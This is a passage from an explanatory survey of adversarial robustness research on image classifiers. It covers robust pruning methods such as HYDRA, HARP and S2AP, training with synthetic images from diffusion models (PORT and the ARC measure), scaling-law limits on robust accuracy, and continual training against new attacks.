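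Storing each weight with fewer bits also saves space. At 8 bits per weight, the 99% pruned VGG-16 lost less than half a point of clean accuracy. Its robustness is harder to judge because rounding the weights removes the gradients that PGD needs, so the team tested it with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and with adversarial examples made for the original network. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 52.4% at 12 bits to 65.4% at 6 bits. Coarser rounding is unlikely to have made the network that much more robust, so the attack had probably become less effective.

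### Where HYDRA ranks now

*Adversarial Pruning* retested published methods with AutoAttack and ranked HYDRA between second and sixth of ten on CIFAR-10. At a 99% pruning ratio, HYDRA came behind two later methods, HARP and Flying Bird.

*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (HARP; Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) keeps HYDRA's way of setting the starting scores but also makes each layer's pruning ratio adjustable, with a penalty whenever the whole network exceeds its target size. HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, to keep the search from pruning mostly the few layers that hold most of the weights. This leaves very little of small layers. The first layer of VGG-16, which processes all the information in the image, has only 1,728 weights, and it keeps 17 of them at a 99% pruning ratio and one or two at 99.9%.

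On CIFAR-10, HARP pruned 99% of VGG-16 without reducing its accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 42.1% before pruning and 42.5% after. HYDRA reached 36.2% at the same pruning level. With 99.9% of the network pruned, HARP reached 32.2% and HYDRA 19.7%.

Most of this advantage came from the layer ratios. When Zhao and Wressnegger gave HYDRA ratios from LAMP, an existing method for ordinary networks, HYDRA's robust accuracy under PGD at 99% pruning rose from 41.5% to 48.0%, close to HARP's 48.7%. ADMM pruning with the same ratios reached 46.4%, well above the original HYDRA, although it selects weights by size. In this test, how many weights were removed from each layer mattered more than which ones. On ImageNet, however, LAMP's ratios made HYDRA worse.

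*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes the score search itself. HYDRA and HARP keep only the top-ranked weights, so a small change in the scores can change which weights survive. S2AP first shifts the scores a short way in the direction that most increases the robust loss, then updates them using the gradient at that point. This is similar to adversarial training, except that it perturbs the scores instead of the image. S2AP also shifts the weights in a similar way during fine-tuning.

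They reported these robust accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| Pruning ratio | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| 95% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 42.2% | 43.0% |

HARP's lead over HYDRA was small at a pruning ratio of 80% and large at 99%. On SVHN, HYDRA outperformed HARP with the same network at all four ratios. The effect of S2AP also varied more on SVHN. With one wide network, it raised HYDRA's robust accuracy by 11 points at 99% and lowered it by 5 points at 95%.

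Piras and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first test of adversarial pruning on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They used HYDRA because HARP's layer ratios do not directly fit the transformer's design. With half the weights removed, robust accuracy was 24.7% without S2AP and 25.9% with it.

*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) introduced another method that beat HYDRA, by about four points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. HYDRA is therefore no longer the best method for extreme pruning on CIFAR-10, but it remains a standard comparison, and HARP builds directly on its scores. ImageNet is still difficult for all these methods. At a 99% pruning ratio, Zhao and Wressnegger measured 11.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for HARP and 10.1% for HYDRA, down from 28.8% before pruning.

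### Other routes to a small robust network

Flying Bird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), learns the connections and the weights together during training. On CIFAR-10, a large network with 80% of its connections removed reached a peak robust accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full network. The gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images was also about three points smaller, so moderate pruning may reduce overfitting.

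Another approach is to start with a small network and add connections. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) enlarged a network in stages during adversarial training, adding capacity where the existing units seemed most fully used. The final network had 21.4% fewer weights than a standard ResNet-18, a far smaller saving than HYDRA's, and needed about the same computation. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 56.9%, compared with 51.7% for the standard network. A version that grew into exactly the standard ResNet-18 reached 56.5%, so the final shape of the network explains little of the gain. Growth may not explain all of it either, because the growing networks also used a technique that steadies training, which plain adversarial training lacks.

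*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) instead questions the threat model. It argues that networks pruned to withstand small pixel changes are less robust to changes that occur in use, such as different lighting, weather or facial expressions. Its method also bases its starting scores on the size of the weights, but it searches for a mask that keeps predictions stable when a generative model alters a feature of the image, such as how much a person is smiling. On photographs of faces, networks with half their weights removed did better on this kind of stability than the unpruned originals. Removing half the weights is much milder than removing 99%, and the method's guarantee is statistical and covers only the kinds of change tested, not every pixel change up to a set size.

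## Does robustness carry over from synthetic images to real ones, and from known attacks to new ones?

Adversarial training needs more data and larger networks than ordinary training. On a small data set, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that this problem, called robust overfitting, disappeared on CIFAR-10 when they added 500,000 photographs from outside the data set. Collecting that many suitable photographs is often impractical.

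In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, with Mittal as senior author, added synthetic images instead. The images came from generative models, which learn to produce new pictures that resemble their training set. For CIFAR-10, these models were trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so the method needed no new photographs. The team called the output of such a model a proxy distribution, meaning an approximation of the distribution of real images.

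They compared two kinds of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to generate images that a second network, trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, classifies as real. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

### How much robustness can be lost on the way to real images

A classifier trained on synthetic images might be robust only on synthetic images. To study this, Sehwag and colleagues used average robustness, the mean distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

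Rob(h, D) = E [ min of d(x, x′) over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ y ]

An input that the classifier already mislabels contributes zero. Unlike robust error, this measure does not depend on a budget.

They then defined the conditional Wasserstein distance between real and proxy data. Within each class, pair real inputs with proxy inputs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, then average the result over the classes. This is an optimal transport cost, with ordinary distance in place of the zeros and ones of the 2019 paper. If the real and proxy data have the same share of each class, then for every classifier

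|Rob(h, real) − Rob(h, proxy)| ≤ conditional Wasserstein distance

The proof pairs each real input x with a proxy input x″ that has the same label. Let x′ be the nearest input to x″ that the classifier gets wrong. Because x and x″ share a label, x′ is also an error for x. By the triangle inequality, the nearest error to x is therefore at most d(x, x″) + d(x″, x′) away. Averaging over all the pairs shows that the real average robustness is at most the proxy average robustness plus the conditional Wasserstein distance. Swapping the roles of real and proxy data shows that the proxy average robustness is at most the real average robustness plus the same distance.

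For example, suppose there is one class, and the classifier labels points on a number line correctly above 0 and incorrectly below it. The real points are 2 and 4, and the proxy points are 1.5 and 4.3. The average robustness is 3 on the real points and 2.9 on the proxy points, a difference of 0.1. The pairing with the smallest average distance matches 2 with 1.5 and 4 with 4.3, at distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so the bound is 0.4. The bound is loose because one proxy point is closer to 0 than its real match and the other is farther away, so the errors partly cancel when averaged. If the proxy points were 1.6 and 3.6, the difference and the bound would both be 0.4.

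The theorem limits how much the average distance can change, but robust accuracy at a fixed budget can change much more. With a budget of 1.8, the classifier in the example withstands attack at both real points but at only one of the two original proxy points. Its robust accuracy is therefore 100% on the real data and 50% on the proxy data, although the average distances differ by only 0.1.

### Measuring closeness with a robust discriminator

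The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples of images. The accuracy of a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, is a poor substitute because the task is too easy. Sehwag and colleagues tried seven generative models, and even a four-layer discriminator was at least 94.6% accurate on each.

They made the test harder by letting an attacker alter every image. If real and synthetic images are close together, small changes are enough to make them indistinguishable. Let A(ε) be the accuracy of the best possible discriminator when the attacker has a budget of ε. The measure, called ARC, is the area between this accuracy and a coin toss:

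ARC = ∫ (A(ε) − ½) dε, from ε = 0 upwards

In the number-line example, a discriminator can be perfect while ε is below 0.15. When ε reaches 0.15, the attacker can move 4 and 4.3 to the same place, and A falls to 0.75. At 0.25, the attacker can also merge 2 with 1.5, and A falls to 0.5. The ARC is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1.

The team proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance is always at least 4 × ARC. In the example the two are equal, at 0.4. In general, a high ARC means that the proxy data is far from the real data, but a low ARC does not guarantee that it is close. Suppose a generator produced perfect pictures but swapped the labels of cats and dogs. The discriminator receives only the pictures, so the ARC would be zero, while the conditional Wasserstein distance could be large. Nobody knows the best discriminator in practice, so the team trained one adversarially at each budget.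 If a discriminator were badly trained, the measured ARC would be too low.

To test whether ARC predicts which generator is most useful, they trained one ResNet-18 classifier per generator, using a million synthetic images and no real ones, and measured its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. They also calculated each generator's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common image-quality score that compares the features a standard network extracts from real and synthetic images. Lower is better for both FID and ARC.

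| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | ARC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 53.1% | 0.06 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 1.09 | 12.96 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 1.19 | 11.26 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 1.43 | 12.61 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 1.55 | 4.61 |

ARC ranked all seven generative models correctly. FID ranked StyleGAN above the diffusion model and put WGAN-ALP last, although WGAN-ALP was the third most useful. ARC was less exact for ordinary training, where it missed some small differences in clean accuracy.

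The same network reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images, so training on a million diffusion images worked better than training on the real data that the diffusion model had learned from. Standard ways of varying a training image, such as covering part of it or blending it with another, produce pictures that stay close to the original. Rebuffi and colleagues argued that generated images may help because they can be more diverse, and so fill gaps between the training images where test images may lie.

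### Training on real and synthetic images together

The full method, PORT, combines the two sources in one loss:

min over θ of γ · E_real [ L ] + (1 − γ) · E_proxy [ L ]

L is again a robust loss, and γ is the weight on real data; γ = 0.4 worked best. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic images, so training took twice as long as usual regardless of how many synthetic images were available.

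For CIFAR-10, the team used 10 million images from the diffusion model. These images came without labels, so the team labeled them with a separate classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Generating each million images took about 24 hours on four graphics cards. The team also used a robust discriminator to sort through 15 million images and pick the 10 million that seemed closest to real ones, but this raised robust accuracy only from 60.3% to 60.6%.

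These are the main results under AutoAttack:

| Data set and budget | Generator | Robust accuracy without synthetic images | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Diffusion | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | StyleGAN | 53.1% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Diffusion | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Diffusion | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| CelebA (faces), ℓ∞ 8/255 | Diffusion | 60.2% | 63.4% |
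| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Diffusion | 28.1% | 28.4% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 87.0% in the first row. The choice of generator mattered a lot on CIFAR-10, where StyleGAN images slightly reduced robust accuracy even though they had the best FID. But on CelebA, a GAN did almost as well as the diffusion model.

The 53.1% baseline came from a 2019 training method. By 2020, another method had raised the same type of network to 56.2% without extra data, according to RobustBench, the public leaderboard. PORT's gain over that network was 4.4 points instead of 7.5.

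Synthetic data could also make up for a smaller network. A ResNet-18 trained with PORT reached 55.7%, compared with 53.4% for a network with 16 times as many weights and no synthetic images.

The gain on ImageNet was tiny. The team added only 400,000 synthetic images to ImageNet's 1.2 million real training images, whereas on CIFAR-10 they had 200 synthetic images for every real one. This may explain much of the difference in gains.

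With PORT, Sehwag and colleagues also raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 66.2%, using randomized smoothing with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.43. The same baseline method reached 63.8% with 500,000 additional real photographs, so the synthetic images were at least as useful as those photographs. This gain is also less likely to be the product of a weak attack.

Rebuffi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the same time. They compared images from a diffusion model, a GAN and a third type of generator, and the diffusion images helped most. They combined these with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and averaged the network's weights during training. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 64.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That network was much larger than the one that reached 60.6%, so the two scores do not show which way of using synthetic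 images is better.

### Better generators

Diffusion models improved quickly over the next two years. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the older model with a newer one, EDM, and kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues. The two models' images looked equally good, but EDM had a lower FID. With a million synthetic images and the same type of network, robust accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.0%. A larger network trained with 50 million images reached 70.7%.

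Image quality may not explain the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues also generated images for a chosen class, so they didn't have to label them separately, and for the million-image experiments they kept only the best-scoring fifth of a larger set. Still, FID, a measure of image quality, seems more useful for comparing diffusion models with each other than with GANs.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) questioned whether image quality is the main reason synthetic images help. They found that a network trained with synthetic data needed fewer internal feature dimensions to classify images accurately, and suggested this may be because synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones.

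Their ImageNet results were also much better than those of 2021. Adding 4 million synthetic images raised robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. These networks had already learned general visual features before adversarial training began, and they used full-size images, so the generator was not the only difference from the earlier experiment.

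Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. This raised the first ImageNet network to 56.4%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 million synthetic images, it raised a vision transformer from 71.3% to 72.0%.

### How far more data and computation can go

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which Sehwag co-authored, found that larger networks did not bring proportionate gains in robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far the gains could go. They trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data sets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted formulas to the results. One of them was

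loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. B and E depend on the FID of the synthetic images, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but E remains no matter how large the network and dataset become.

The formula suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computation and 300 million different synthetic images, they reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7%.

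That 73.71% was still the top score on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). All top ten entries use at least one network trained with synthetic images. The best entry from Sehwag and colleagues' 2021 paper ranks 22nd, with a robust accuracy of 62.79%. But the leaderboard may lag behind current research, since Bunzel found that its 98 robust networks for this threat model all date from 2018 to 2024.

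Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation. They estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. These are long extrapolations from much smaller experiments, and a better training method could change them.

To see why the limit might be real, three members of the team also tried to label the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In some, the attack had created a convincing picture of a different class.

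A perturbation of up to 8/255 can therefore sometimes change an image's true label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. Three raters from the research team are too few to estimate the human score precisely, but the altered images are direct evidence that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

### Attacks that appear after training

More data does not solve the problem of an attacker who changes methods. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, including Mittal, trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks and then tested it with StAdv, an attack that slightly warps an image. The network's robust accuracy was 69.7% against ℓ2 attacks and 2.1% against StAdv. The team wanted to update such a network quickly without losing its existing robustness.

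They proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

M · average of [ Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x) ] + a sampling error

Here Δ₁(x) and Δ₂(x) are the farthest distances that the two attacks can move the network's raw outputs for image x, and M is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with those outputs. Their method, adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), penalizes this distance for an attack used in training. It cannot directly control the distance for an unknown attack, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness to one.

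In the first test, ALR raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. ALR also reduced forgetting. When the team fine-tuned the networks on StAdv alone, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell by 24 points without ALR and by 8 points with it.

They then introduced four attacks one at a time and measured the share of images that the network classified correctly under all of them. With one fine-tuning method, ALR raised this share from 29.4% to 34.9%. Training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Across 144 pairs of old and new attacks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using ALR during fine-tuning usually helped, by up to 8.7 points.

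Protection against a wide range of unknown attacks remained poor. When the team trained a network only on ℓ2 attacks and tested it on twelve types of attack, ALR raised the share of images the network classified correctly under all twelve from 0.1% to 5.9%.
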